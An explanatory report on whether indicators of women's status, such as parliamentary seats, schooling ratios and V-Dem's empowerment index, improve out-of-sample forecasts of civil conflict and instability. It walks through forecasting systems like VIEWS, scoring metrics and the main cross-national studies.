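# Do gender-based indicators improve forecasts of political violence and instability?

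## How conflict forecasts are made and scored

Conflict forecasters use current information to estimate where organised violence will start, continue or get worse over the coming months or years. Governments and United Nations agencies use the forecasts to plan aid and, less often, to try to prevent war. Most forecasting models rely on records of past fighting, national income, population and type of government. Gender-based indicators measure how women live and are treated in a country. Examples include women's share of seats in parliament, how often armed groups commit rape, and how much abuse women receive online. Researchers and advocates argue that these measures provide warning of democratic decline and of political violence, which means organised violence for political ends, including civil war, fighting between non-state groups, attacks on civilians and terrorism.

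*The Risks of Gender-Blind Conflict Analysis*, a 2026 article by the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security for the website Just Security, makes one of the strongest cases for gender-based indicators. It calls women's status and safety "powerful, consistent predictors" of a country's peacefulness, even where no war is under way. The institute argues that sexual and gender-based violence by armed groups is an early sign of escalation. It also argues that a rise in sexual violence during quiet years can predict a return to combat, because rebel groups often use such violence to bond their fighters and a rise suggests that they are recruiting. It adds that civil war is less likely to resume where women take a larger part in public life after the fighting ends.

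The claims about extremism rest on several kinds of research. An analysis of more than 155 countries found a link between the subordination of women and the willingness of men and boys to commit political violence. In Indonesia, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Libya, researchers found that sexist beliefs and tolerance of violence against women predicted support for violent extremism better than religiosity, age, education or employment did. In Nigeria, tracking women's presence in public places gave a useful guide to how safe a community felt. The institute also says that online and physical attacks on women are often the first sign of democratic backsliding, in which those in power gradually weaken elections, courts, media or civil liberties.

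GIWPS now makes its own forecasts. Its *Conflicts to Watch Report* (2026) draws on a tracker with 80 indicators, some numerical and some written assessments, for 27 conflict-affected settings, and profiles ten settings based on its experts' predictions. The tracker can be used to follow how a war develops, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the same indicators would have predicted a new war in a country at peace, because every setting it covers already has a conflict or is affected by one.

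### What forecasters try to predict

Conflict forecasts can target incidence or onset, and onset is much harder to predict. Incidence means that a country has any armed conflict in a given year, new or continuing. Onset means that a conflict starts in a country that was at peace. A forecaster who copied last year's list of conflicts would get most of next year's incidence right but miss every onset. An indicator that is correlated with incidence may therefore do little more than identify countries that are already fighting, so it matters which of the two a study tested.

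Newer systems, such as the public Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecast how many people will die. This is difficult because the monthly death count is zero 87 percent of the time for countries and 99 percent of the time for small map squares, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). With so many zeros, an average can hide important differences. A place with a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths can have the same expected value, 1.2, as a place where one or two people die every month, but an aid agency would treat the two quite differently. Backsliding has no death toll, so researchers usually measure it from experts' ratings of a country's institutions.

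The death counts come mostly from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Its staff log violent events, largely from news reports, with a date, a place and an estimate of the dead. They separate state-based conflict, in which a government is one of the sides, from non-state conflict between armed groups and from one-sided violence against civilians. A conflict enters the final yearly data once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) updates weekly and covers protests as well as violence. Its counts can differ greatly from UCDP's. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) gives the example of Mexico in 2021, where ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP counted 28, because only ACLED includes killings by unnamed armed groups. A gender-based indicator that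 closely tracks gang violence could therefore score well against one dataset and poorly against the other.

Forecasters get data on political institutions from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a dataset of expert ratings by country and year. Such ratings are structural indicators, which change slowly. Dynamic indicators, such as the number of protests or the number of women at a market, can change within weeks or months.

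Poor countries see more violent conflict than rich ones, and the poorest have the least data. Murphy and colleagues report that in half of African states, national surveys of livelihoods are an average of 6.5 years apart. Data on women are incomplete almost everywhere. According to the Georgetown Institute, only half of the indicators in national databases break results down by sex. Forecasters who want to use an indicator on women therefore have to drop countries or estimate the missing values. The indicator may then perform poorly because the data are bad, or well only because the test was limited to countries that keep good records.

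### How VIEWS produces a forecast

VIEWS publishes its data and code, so an outsider can follow each step. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure for a version that covers Africa.

The team first defines conflict as at least 25 battle deaths in a month for a country, and at least one for a map square of roughly 55 by 55 kilometres.

At country level, the system combines 16 models, most of which cover a single theme. One uses the severity of past violence and the time since it stopped, and another uses the wars of neighbouring countries. Others use V-Dem's ratings, population, or the World Bank's figures on poverty, health and inequality. Another group uses data that change monthly: protests and violence from ACLED, elections and coup risk, drought, and the warnings in CrisisWatch, a bulletin from the International Crisis Group. Most of the models are random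 forests, which build many decision trees (1,000 here) on random portions of the data and combine their predictions.

To evaluate its models, the team first trains them on data from January 1990 to December 2012, fitting a separate version of each for every horizon from one to 36 months. The six-month version pairs the predictors for January 2005 with whether conflict occurred in July 2005, and so on for every month in the period. The team then runs the models on January 2013 to December 2015, which it left out of the training, and uses the results to adjust the probabilities and to give the better models more weight in a combined forecast, or ensemble. Finally, it refits the models on 1990 to 2015, forecasts January 2016 to December 2018, and compares those forecasts with what UCDP recorded.

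That last comparison is an out-of-sample test, which scores a model on cases not used to build it. Later years make the best test cases. Because wars last a long time, a model tested on randomly chosen months would have trained on the months before and after each one, and could easily infer what happened in between.

To forecast future months, the team slides the window forward. Using data up to December 2019, it issued probabilities for every month from January 2020 to December 2022, and it expected Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia to pass the 25-death mark in eight or nine months of each year. It also checked the forecasts it had published between July 2018 and December 2019 and found that they had done about as well as the out-of-sample test had suggested. This is the strongest check, because the model could not have been tuned to events that had not yet happened.

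The current version forecasts the number of deaths. In late 2025 PRIO (2025) projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan for 2026. It also reported that the system had correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Repeating the previous year's list would probably have done well too, so it is difficult to judge any forecast by its hits alone.

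### Precision, recall and the scores that forecasters use

Suppose a model forecasts whether conflict will start in each of 1,000 country-years, and conflicts start in 50 of them. The base rate, or the share of country-years in which a conflict starts, is 5 percent. The model predicts a conflict in 100 country-years and is right about 30 of them.

| | Conflict started | No conflict started | Total |
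|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No alarm | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model raises 100 alarms and catches 30 of the 50 events that occur. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, is 30 percent. Its recall, the share of events that the alarms caught, is 60 percent. Random alarms would have a precision of about 5 percent, so the model is six times as precise as chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. The 70 false alarms would do little harm if each led to a diplomat's visit, but people would abandon the system if each led to an evacuation.

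Accuracy is a poor measure here. The model classifies 910 of 1,000 cases correctly, or 91 percent, but predicting peace in every case would be correct 95 percent of the time.

Most models produce a probability for each case, and the number of alarms depends on where the user sets the cut-off. If the forecaster in the example lowered the cut-off until there were 200 alarms, and 40 of them were right, recall would rise to 80 percent and precision would fall to 20 percent. Plotting precision against recall at every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A perfect model scores 1, while one that ranks cases at random scores about the base rate, which is 0.05 in this example.

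*ViEWS*, the 2019 paper by Hegre, Allansson and colleagues on the forecasting system of that name, gives AUPRC priority over the older AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen conflict case ranks above a randomly chosen peaceful one, and it rewards models that are good at recognising peace. AUPRC ignores easy correct predictions of peace, but its baseline depends on how common conflict is, so two AUPRC values are comparable only when they come from the same forecasting problem. The 2019 system scored 0.869 for countries and 0.277 for map squares, and the second score is not a poor result because violence in any one square is so rare.

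The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for conflict and 0 for peace, so lower is better. If the forecaster in the example gave every alarm a probability of 30 percent and every other case 2.2 percent, the Brier score would be 0.041. Assigning 5 percent to every case would give 0.0475, and assigning zero to every case would give 0.05. These scores are close because nearly all the cases are peaceful, so a low Brier score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a simple forecast.

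Real onset forecasts have done much worse than the invented one. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used 1999 estimates from one of the most cited statistical models of civil war, published by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003, to forecast the years 2000 to 2009. That period had 1,310 country-years and 40 onsets. With the cut-off at a probability of 10 percent, the model caught 15 onsets and raised 245 false alarms, so its precision was about 6 percent and its recall 38 percent. With the cut-off at 50 percent, it caught two onsets and raised no false alarms. Its Brier score was 0.03, close to a perfect 0, but a forecast of zero risk for every country in every year would have scored about the same.

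The test was harsh because Ward and colleagues let a country's risk accumulate with each year of peace, which increases false alarms toward the end of the decade, and because Fearon and Laitin had not designed their model for forecasting. Still, although many of the model's variables were statistically significant, it could not distinguish the countries where civil wars would begin next from the many that stayed at peace.

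### Why a significant variable may not help

A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely to turn up by chance if there were no relationship. Studies of women's status and war, like most of political science, usually treat significance as the standard of proof. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the statistical significance and predictive power of each variable in two of the most influential models of civil war. They concluded that the field's focus on significance could badly mislead policymakers, and that years of significant results had given little guidance on where the next war would start.

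An attribute can have a real relationship with conflict and still be nearly worthless for forecasting it. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 country-years, half have some attribute, and conflict starts in 6 percent of that half and 4 percent of the other. If the country-years are independent, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is below one in 100,000, so the difference is statistically significant. But a forecast that predicted conflict wherever the attribute was present would raise 5,000 alarms, of which only 300 would be correct. Its precision would be 6 percent, against a base rate of 5 percent. With enough data, even a very small difference becomes significant, but a useful forecast needs a difference large enough to separate one country from another.

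The other common reason an indicator fails to improve forecasts is that it overlaps with variables already in the model. Suppose women's legal rights are weakest mainly in poor countries with a recent war. A measure of those rights would correlate quite strongly with conflict, but it would add almost nothing to a model that already included income and recent war.

Scores also depend on how the test data are held back. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, reran the two civil war models with cross-validation, which splits the data at random into four parts, fits the model on three, scores it on the fourth, and repeats until each part has been the test. The Fearon and Laitin model reached an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance, and the other, by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, reached 0.81. On the later years that Ward and colleagues used in 2013, the Fearon and Laitin model scored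 0.65. Some of the drop probably comes from Ward and colleagues' accumulating method, but a random split lets a model train on the same decades it is tested on, which a forecaster cannot do.

A variable can also improve a forecast without causing conflict. CrisisWatch warnings do not cause wars, but VIEWS uses them because the analysts who write them notice tensions that no dataset has picked up. Murphy and colleagues likewise distinguish forecasting from conflict modelling, which looks for causes. For gender-based indicators, this means that showing whether low female status causes war does not show whether it helps forecast war.

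### Why recent violence dominates

The 2019 VIEWS paper shows that gender indicators have to improve on forecasts that are already strong. Hegre and colleagues began with a model that used only the share of months since 1990 in which a country had been in conflict. They then added predictors grouped by theme and scored each version on state-based conflict in African countries from 2015 to 2017.

| Predictors in the model | AUPRC | Brier score |
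|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of months in conflict | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus recent conflict history | 0.851 | 0.066 |
| The same, plus conflict history and economy | 0.830 | 0.067 |
| The same, plus conflict history and demography | 0.838 | 0.064 |
| The same, plus conflict history and political institutions | 0.778 | 0.068 |
| All themes together | 0.807 | 0.069 |
| Full ensemble | 0.869 | 0.093 |

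Recent violence greatly improved the forecasts. Adding income, population and political institutions to the model one at a time then lowered the AUPRC, although each has decades of research behind it. Only the full ensemble, which averages 24 models, had a higher AUPRC than conflict history alone, but the margin was small and its Brier score was worse. If national income adds little to a record of recent fighting, it will be hard to improve forecasts with an index of women's status.

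Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, give three reasons why past conflict helps predict future conflict. Wars tend to recur. Conflict history is also often the only information that is both local and up to date, since figures on income or institutions arrive late and change little from month to month. And past violence stands in for unmeasured causes, such as grievances or weapons stocks, that have already led to violence once. Structural data vary too little to show when a crisis will happen, so current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out.

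Later results are similar. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the HydraNet model uses only the pattern of past violence across space and time. It had higher average precision (a close relative of AUPRC) than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also uses political and economic predictors, for all three UCDP types of violence. But forecasts that rely on past violence can reproduce it too closely. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many.

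Forecasts are weakest for new wars. In the VIEWS team's earlier prediction competition, even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places, and a forecast of no change beat most of the entries. PRIO's long-range forecasts from 2011 had the same weakness. *Can We Predict Civil War?*, also from PRIO, checks them against events up to 2018 and finds that they correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 but missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011.

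Hegre and colleagues found in 2020 that slow-moving, or structural, factors matter more the further ahead a forecast looks. In forecasts 36 months ahead, the model using the World Bank's social and economic data contributed more to the ensemble than any other, including models based on conflict history. Structural models also did well at forecasting new conflicts one to three years ahead. Most national measures of women's status are structural, so their best chance of improving forecasts is for conflict onset a few years ahead. Attacks on women or their absence from a market can change quickly, so these indicators would have to improve on protest counts and news reports in forecasts weeks or months ahead.

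### Added predictive value

The 2020 VIEWS paper also offers a way to settle such questions. Hegre and colleagues removed each of the 16 country-level models in turn and recomputed the ensemble's AUPRC for the test years to see how much it changed. To account for chance, they estimated the score's standard error from 100,000 random resamples of the forecasts. They would have dropped any model that lowered the ensemble's score by more than half a standard error, but they kept all 16. One of these, trained only on conflict onsets, scored badly by itself because most conflict in the data is continuing conflict, but it was better than the others at predicting the first month of a war. A model built on gender-based indicators could also be useful despite a weak overall score, so it should be tested the same way.

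An indicator's added predictive value is the gain in out-of-sample accuracy from adding it to a model that already has the usual predictors. These are mainly recent violence, followed by income, population and political institutions. A study cannot measure this gain if it leaves out recent violence or scores the model on the data it was fitted to.

Lead time is how long before an event a signal appears, and it must be counted from the day the data become available. An index that covers a calendar year and is published the following spring can't help forecast a war that starts in December of the year it covers, however closely the two are correlated in hindsight. A gender-based indicator is therefore useful for forecasting if it improves out-of-sample accuracy beyond what the usual predictors achieve, and does so early enough for someone to act.

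## Women's status and civil war in cross-national studies

Most of the evidence that women's status predicts peace comes from studies that compare many countries over many years. Researchers record whether each country had an armed conflict in each year, then test whether conflict was more common where women had less power, schooling or safety. Nearly a hundred studies now report some link between inequality and violence, but they differ widely in what they count as inequality, and most were designed to explain war rather than forecast it.

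### Why women's status might affect war

Political scientists explain the link in two main ways. The participation explanation is based on surveys in which women, on average, support the use of force less than men do. Its proponents argue that governments will choose violence less often if women vote, sit in parliament and run organisations. Bussmann (2010), in *Political and Socio-Economic Aspects of Gender Equality*, adds that women have self-interested reasons to avoid war. More men die in combat, but hunger, dirty water and ruined hospitals hurt women more, and war narrows women's usual lead in life expectancy. A woman's wage also eases the pressure on her husband to earn money by joining a rebel group. Bussmann concedes that women's employment could have the opposite effect if it leaves young men without work, since recruits are mainly unemployed young men.

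The norms explanation puts less weight on women's own choices. It holds that where men rule the family by force, both sexes learn to treat domination as a normal way to settle disputes and carry that lesson into politics. *Primed for Violence* (Caprioli 2005) ties this to nationalism. Leaders who want to raise an army often cast men as protectors and women as mothers of the nation, and such appeals should work less well in a society that treats the sexes as equals.

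The two explanations suggest different indicators for forecasting. If participation matters, the number of women in office should help predict war. If norms matter, a government could fill half its parliament with women by quota without changing the risk of war.

### Fertility, jobs and seats in parliament

The statistical work began with conflict between countries. In 2000, Mary Caprioli found that countries with greater gender equality were less likely to enter disputes with other countries. She measured equality by women's share of parliament, the number of years since women won the vote, women's share of the labour force and the fertility rate. In *Primed for Violence* (2005), she tested whether more equal countries also had less internal conflict from 1960 to 2001.

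Caprioli counted a country as having an internal conflict in any year when fighting between the government and a group of its citizens killed at least 25 people. This measures the incidence of conflict rather than its onset, although she controlled for conflict in the previous decade and for the number of years at peace. Her logit model, which estimates how each variable shifts the odds of conflict, also controlled for income per person, economic growth, type of government, and the presence and number of minorities facing discrimination.

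Her main measure of inequality was whether women had more than three children on average. She chose it because high fertility tends to go with less schooling, less paid work and less say in the family. Splitting countries into two groups also let her fill in missing years, since a country with 6.5 births per woman in 1985 and 6 in 1988 was clearly above three in the years between. Countries above three births per woman had 1.83 times the odds of conflict of the other countries.

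This measure is flawed because fertility also tracks poverty. Birth rates fall as countries grow richer, more children survive and families move to cities. Poor countries also have more civil wars, for reasons that may be unrelated to how men treat women. Caprioli controlled for income per person, but that only roughly captures the differences between a poor rural country and a rich urban one.

She reported a much larger effect for women's work, but overstated it more than tenfold. She wrote that a country where women make up 10 percent of the labour force is about 29 times as likely to have a conflict as one where they make up 40 percent. The coefficient in her table is −0.027 per percentage point, so a gap of 30 points changes the odds by a factor of e^(0.027 × 30), or about 2.2. She seems to have reached her figure of 29.1 by multiplying the odds ratio for a single point, 0.97, by 30,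 when the model requires compounding it. A doubling of the odds is still worth knowing about.

Also in 2005, Erik Melander used three measures: whether the country's leader was a woman, women's share of parliament, and the ratio of women to men in higher education. According to Bussmann, he found less internal conflict where women held a larger share of parliament and where higher education was more equal. There were too few women leaders to learn much from a statistical test.

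### Wealth and good government as rival explanations

Bussmann suspected that these measures were proxies for wealth, democracy and good governance, because countries with those traits have fewer civil wars and also have more women in school, at work and in office. She therefore tested seven measures one at a time on 110 countries from 1985 to 2000, controlling for income, growth, population, type of government and quality of governance. Her outcome was onset in the following year, which makes her study closer to forecasting than Caprioli's.

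Women's share of parliament was not significantly related to onset, even when she removed governance or income from the model. Neither was the number of years since women won the vote. Women's share of the labour force was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10 percent level, which is a lenient standard. In an ordinary two-sided test, the probability of seeing a result that strong by chance would be about one in five.

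The ratio of girls to boys in secondary school did much better. Its coefficient of −2.55 means that a country with equal enrolment has about 40 percent lower odds of a new conflict than a country with 80 girls for every 100 boys. Women's life expectancy was also strongly related to peace, but Bussmann points out that it rises and falls with men's, so it reflects general welfare more than equality. The ratio of women's to men's life expectancy met only the lenient standard.

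In Bussmann's model with women's labour force share, higher income went with lower risk, but income had no clear effect in her models with women's life expectancy or the schooling ratio. Those two measures probably carry some of the same information as income. Bussmann also left out years of peace and wars in neighbouring countries to keep the model simple, so her results cannot show that schooling adds predictive value.

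### Physical safety and family law

Valerie Hudson and her colleagues argued that how men treat women at home matters most, and that counting women's seats in parliament misses this. They built the WomanStats database to record it. According to GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, the database covers 174 countries and more than 300 variables on law, statistics and everyday practice, including domestic violence and women's ownership of land.

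In work published in 2013, Hudson and colleagues used three measures of women's status: women's physical security, the degree to which family law and polygyny disadvantage women, and the gap between what the law promises women and what happens in practice. They offer a version of the norms explanation, in which societies that tolerate violence in the household are more prone to large-scale violence. A 2015 study by Hudson, Bowen and Nielsen found more political violence where patriarchal clans hold power. Other researchers disagree about why polygyny is linked with war. Some argue that the practice itself causes conflict, and others that both come from contempt for women.

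These measures come closer to the theory than fertility does. They are harder to collect, however, and like fertility they are structural indicators.

### Two centuries of data

The broadest test uses V-Dem's Women's Political Empowerment Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages three parts. The civil liberties part covers freedom of movement, freedom from forced labour, property rights and access to justice. The civil society part covers women's freedom to discuss politics, their role in civic organisations and their share of journalists. The political participation part combines women's share of the legislature with experts' judgement of how evenly men and women share political power.

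Dahlum and Wig (2018), in *Peace Above the Glass Ceiling*, combined the index with conflict records back to 1817. They used UCDP data, which have a threshold of 25 deaths, for years after 1945, and Correlates of War data, which count only wars with at least 1,000 deaths, for earlier years. V-Dem's historical data lack the index's political participation component, so they averaged the other two components for the full two centuries.

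They paired each country's score with whether a civil conflict began there in the following year. They dropped the later years of each conflict, leaving only onsets and years of peace. They controlled for income per person, population, and V-Dem's electoral democracy score, and included the square of that score because regimes between democracy and dictatorship tend to have the most civil wars. They also included the time since the last conflict, with its square and cube, and a separate term for each calendar year to account for worldwide trends.

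The index had a strong negative relationship with onset. In a simulation from the two-century model, with everything else at its average, moving the index from its lowest value to its highest cut the annual risk of a new conflict from roughly 30 percent to around 5 percent. These levels are too high to describe real countries. Conflicts began in only 1.6 percent of the country-years in the data, about a third of the risk simulated for the safest country. Dahlum and Wig also ran the same test with a linear model, which estimates changes in probability directly. In that model, the same increase in the index cut annual risk by about four percentage points instead of 25, which is still large relative to the base rate of 1.6 percent.

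#### Comparing a country with itself

Countries differ in lasting ways that no dataset records, such as their terrain, colonial history or religious traditions. A model can account for these differences by giving each country its own baseline, known as a country fixed effect. The estimate then depends only on whether a country had fewer onsets in periods when its women had more power. The table shows the index's coefficient with and without country fixed effects, from models that include all the controls.

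| Period and index | With region effects | With country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1817–2013, two-part index | −1.49 (significant) | −0.86 (not significant) |
| 1900–2013, full index | −2.71 (significant) | −2.87 (significant) |
| 1946–2013, full index | −2.69 (significant) | −2.73 (significant) |

Over two centuries, the result depends on lasting differences between countries. Dahlum and Wig think this is because women's status barely changed in the 1800s and because the older index leaves out political participation. After 1900, the estimate holds even when the model includes country baselines, unlike many findings about civil war. But that model can't use countries that never had an onset, so the sample for the years since 1946 falls from 169 countries to 77.

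#### Which countries, and when

A worked example shows what the coefficient means for a forecaster. Take a country with a 10 percent risk of a new conflict next year. Its odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. Suppose its score on the index rises by 0.05, which would be a big step for a single year. With the 1946–2013 coefficient of −2.69, the new odds are

0.111 × e^(−2.69 × 0.05) = 0.111 × 0.874 = 0.097

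and odds of 0.097 correspond to a risk of 8.9 percent. No government would change its plans over that difference. At the average risk of 1.6 percent, the same step would bring the figure down to 1.4 percent.

If a country that scores 0.3 has a 10 percent risk, an otherwise similar country that scores 0.8 has a 2.8 percent risk. The index can therefore distinguish between high-risk and low-risk countries far better than it can predict when a war will start. Dahlum and Wig also repeated the two-century analysis with scores from two, five and ten years before the outcome, and the coefficient was about −1.5 each time. Because a ten-year-old score works as well as a recent one, the index can't be used to show that this year is more dangerous than last year.

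The index may still be useful for forecasts a few years ahead, and this is easy to test because it goes back to 1900 for most countries. In an appendix, Dahlum and Wig found that adding the index made their model slightly more accurate, but they tested the model on randomly held-back data rather than on later years.

#### Participation or norms?

Dahlum and Wig also tried to tell the two explanations apart. When they entered the three parts of the index together, only political participation kept a significant link with peace. They treat this result cautiously because gains in one part often cause gains in another. Among the separate items, experts' ratings of how men and women share power had the strongest relationship with peace, followed by the share of women among journalists. Women's share of the legislature, a usual proxy, was not significant here or in Bussmann's study, so it seems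 to be a poor measure of whether women hold power.

Two World Values Survey questions measured norms by asking whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce and whether men make better political leaders. From 1980 onward, countries with more egalitarian answers had fewer onsets, even when the model included the empowerment index. Adding the answers also shrank the index's coefficient by about a third, which suggests that the index partly captures attitudes.

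This evidence is weaker than the rest. The survey has run in only a few waves, so no country has more than five observations, and the other years are imputed. The index was no longer significant when the model included both country fixed effects and the survey answers.

In the journal version, Dahlum and Wig (2020) keep the main finding and still credit both participation and culture. The article's abstract stresses participation from below, for instance in civil society, whereas the working paper stressed women in positions of power. The link between the whole index and peace seems better supported than any claim about which part of the index matters most.

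### Four concepts in place of one

The studies so far treat women's fertility, schooling, legislative seats and safety as measures of gender equality. Karim and Hill (2018), in *The Study of Gender and Women in Cross-National Political Science Research*, argue that none of them measures it. As feminist theorists use the term, gender equality concerns how a society defines masculine and feminine roles and ranks one above the other. That ranking could persist even if women held half the seats in a legislature. Karim and Hill add that they have made the same mistake in their own work.

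Because "equality" is used loosely, two studies of it may be about different things. Several researchers have found that measures of women's social, economic and political standing correlate only weakly with each other. Results can also depend on the proxy. Karim and Hill cite a study of whether civil wars restart, in which women's literacy and seats in parliament lowered the risk while fertility and women's employment did not. It is hard to say whether that supports or undermines the claim that equality lowers the risk.

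Karim and Hill (2024) address this problem in *Positioning Women in Conflict Studies* by dividing the subject into four concepts: women's inclusion, women's rights, harm to women, and beliefs about women's roles. The studies described above fit roughly under these concepts as follows.

| Concept | Measures in earlier studies | Results for civil conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Share of parliament, share of the labour force, experts' ratings of women's political power | Seats not significant for Bussmann or for Dahlum and Wig; experts' ratings of power strongly linked to peace |
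| Rights | Property rights, access to justice, freedom of movement, family law | Of V-Dem's civil liberties, only access to justice significant by itself |
| Harm to women | Women's physical security | Central to the argument of Hudson and colleagues |
| Beliefs about roles | Survey answers on jobs and political leaders | Egalitarian answers linked to peace, with many survey years estimated |

Fertility doesn't fit any single row because it reflects work, rights, health and income, which is also a reason to be wary of it as an indicator.

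Karim and Hill use latent variable models to measure such concepts. Researchers cannot observe women's security directly, but they can observe several things that depend on it. The model treats each of these as an imperfect signal and estimates the level of security that best accounts for all of them together. It gives more weight to signals that agree with the others. It also attaches a margin of error to each country's score, and the margin widens where data are missing, so a country with poor records can stay in the analysis.

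In the 2024 book they relate each concept to four outcomes: the onset of wars between states, the onset of conflicts within states, state repression, and terrorism. The links vary with the aspect of women's status and the type of violence, which weakens the broad claim that women's status predicts political violence. A forecaster who accepted this finding would test inclusion, rights, harm and beliefs separately against each kind of violence, and would expect some of these measures not to predict some kinds of violence.

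Research on protest gives another reason to analyze different outcomes separately. A 2017 study by Susanne Schaftenaar, which Dahlum and Wig describe, found that countries with more equal schooling and lower fertility were more likely to see a nonviolent campaign begin, relative to either armed conflict or no conflict. Such indicators would predict less instability if the term meant civil war and more if it meant mass demonstrations.

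### Does the link survive wealth and democracy?

In Dahlum and Wig's analysis of the years since 1946, the link between women's status and peace grew stronger as they added controls. This is the best reply to the objection that wealth and democracy produce both equality and peace, since controlling for wealth should weaken the link if wealth explained it. In a linear model without the economic and political controls, moving from 0 to 1 on the index lowered annual risk by 6.6 percentage points. The reduction was 10.1 points after controlling for income, population and democracy. It was 13.5 points with a full set of controls that included schooling, inequality, infant mortality, urbanisation and fertility, which Caprioli used to measure gender inequality.

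A standard measure of robustness divides the controlled estimate by the amount that the controls moved it, which here gives 13.5 / (13.5 − 6.6), or about 2. For the true effect to be zero, unmeasured factors would have to matter about twice as much as the measured ones and push the estimate the opposite way. Dahlum and Wig call the figure only moderately strong. The calculation also assumes that the unmeasured factors behave like the measured ones, which no one can check.

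Democracy is harder to control for because it overlaps with the women's empowerment index by construction. V-Dem's measure of electoral democracy depends partly on who may vote, so it rises when women win the vote. A model that holds democracy constant therefore estimates the association between civil war and whatever part of women's empowerment is left over, and it's not obvious what that part is. If the model leaves democracy out, the index's association with civil war may just reflect free elections.

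#### The plough

Dahlum and Wig tried to get around these problems with an instrument, which is something that affects war only by changing women's status. They used historical plough farming. Economists have found that societies that farmed with ploughs in the distant past tended to treat men as breadwinners, and that women in their modern descendants have less power. If ancient ploughing affects modern civil war only through women's status, then comparing plough and non-plough societies shows the effect of status.

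Here each country supplied one observation, with its average score on the index and the share of years from 1900 to 2015 that it spent in civil conflict. The plough was a weak predictor of women's empowerment. Its F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 3.3, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10. The estimated effect of empowerment on war was not significant. Adding the land's suitability for farming as an instrument raised the F-statistic to 6.7. Two further instruments, for whether couples traditionally lived with the wife's or the husband's family, did not help.

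Weak instruments like these give erratic estimates. With both the plough and farm suitability as instruments, the model implied that moving from 0 to 1 on the index would cut the share of years in conflict by 128 percentage points, which is impossible. The score reached 19 only when Dahlum and Wig dropped democracy from the model, and they acknowledge that democracy might then be responsible for the result. Regions that farmed early also formed states early, and an old, capable state may prevent rebellion whatever the position of women. Dahlum and Wig control for early political hierarchies and modern income, but call the evidence far from conclusive.

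The evidence from the plough does little to settle whether empowering women causes peace, and the journal abstract doesn't mention it. The fixed-effect results since 1900 are better evidence that it does, though they can't rule out a change that affected both women's status and the risk of war in the same decades, such as a broad shift toward liberal attitudes.

### When war changes women's status

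War may also affect women's status. Wars take men away to fight and open jobs to women, who often keep them afterwards. Women's groups campaign for peace and sometimes win places in the negotiations, and postwar constitutions then include guarantees that earlier ones lacked. Warren (2026), in *Conflict as Catalyst*, treats the period after a war as a chance for women to gain power by taking new leadership posts, helping write constitutions and founding parties. Webster, Chen and Beardsley (2019), in *Conflict, Peace, and the Evolution of Women's Empowerment*, studied 1900 to 2015 and found that war can increase women's empowerment in the short and medium term.

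Dahlum and Wig, by contrast, found that countries where a conflict had ended within the past three, five or ten years scored lower on the index than they otherwise would have. The drop was small, between 0.010 and 0.014 on a scale where the typical spread between countries is 0.24. They also tested whether onsets were more common in countries whose scores were about to change, and found no sign of this five, eight or ten years ahead.

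How wars end may explain some of the disagreement. Olsson and Joshi (2021), in *War termination and women's political rights*, studied 205 endings of civil wars in 69 countries since 1989. Women's political rights improved significantly more after the warring sides negotiated and carried out a comprehensive peace agreement than after other kinds of ending, even after accounting for the agreement's clauses on women's rights. Dahlum and Wig pooled all endings, including small rebellions that the army crushed or that faded away, so their average could easily be negative even if the negotiated cases were positive.

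Either pattern would cause problems for a forecast. If wars raise women's status, some countries with high scores will have just stopped fighting, and such countries are the most likely to return to war. The index would make them look safer than they are. If wars lower women's status, a low score partly reflects recent war, which the forecaster's conflict data already measure more precisely. This second problem may affect Bussmann's result for life expectancy. Civil war narrows the gap between women's and men's life expectancy, and her model does not include past conflict, so a narrow gap may simply reflect a recent war.

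#### Countries that have just stopped fighting

Women's gains after a war might also help the peace to last. *Female Participation and Civil War Relapse*, by Demeritt, Nichols and Kelly (2014), finds that women's literacy and parliamentary seats were linked to a lower risk of relapse, but fertility and employment were not. They argue that the end of a war briefly loosens old rules and lets women into public life, and that women's aversion to violence then makes a return to fighting less likely. *Governing Well after War*, by Shair-Rosenfield and Wood (2017), finds that peace after negotiated settlements lasts longer where women hold more seats in the legislature. They suggest that this is because legislatures with more women put social spending ahead of military spending, and because the public comes to see politicians as more honest and capable.

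Among countries that have just signed a peace deal, the share of women in parliament seems to matter for whether fighting resumes, although it showed no clear link with onset in the wider samples. The narrower sample may explain the difference, because these countries vary less in income and conflict history than countries worldwide, which leaves more room for another factor to separate those that relapse from those that recover. They also have a much higher base rate of new fighting, so a modest difference in odds is more useful to a forecaster.

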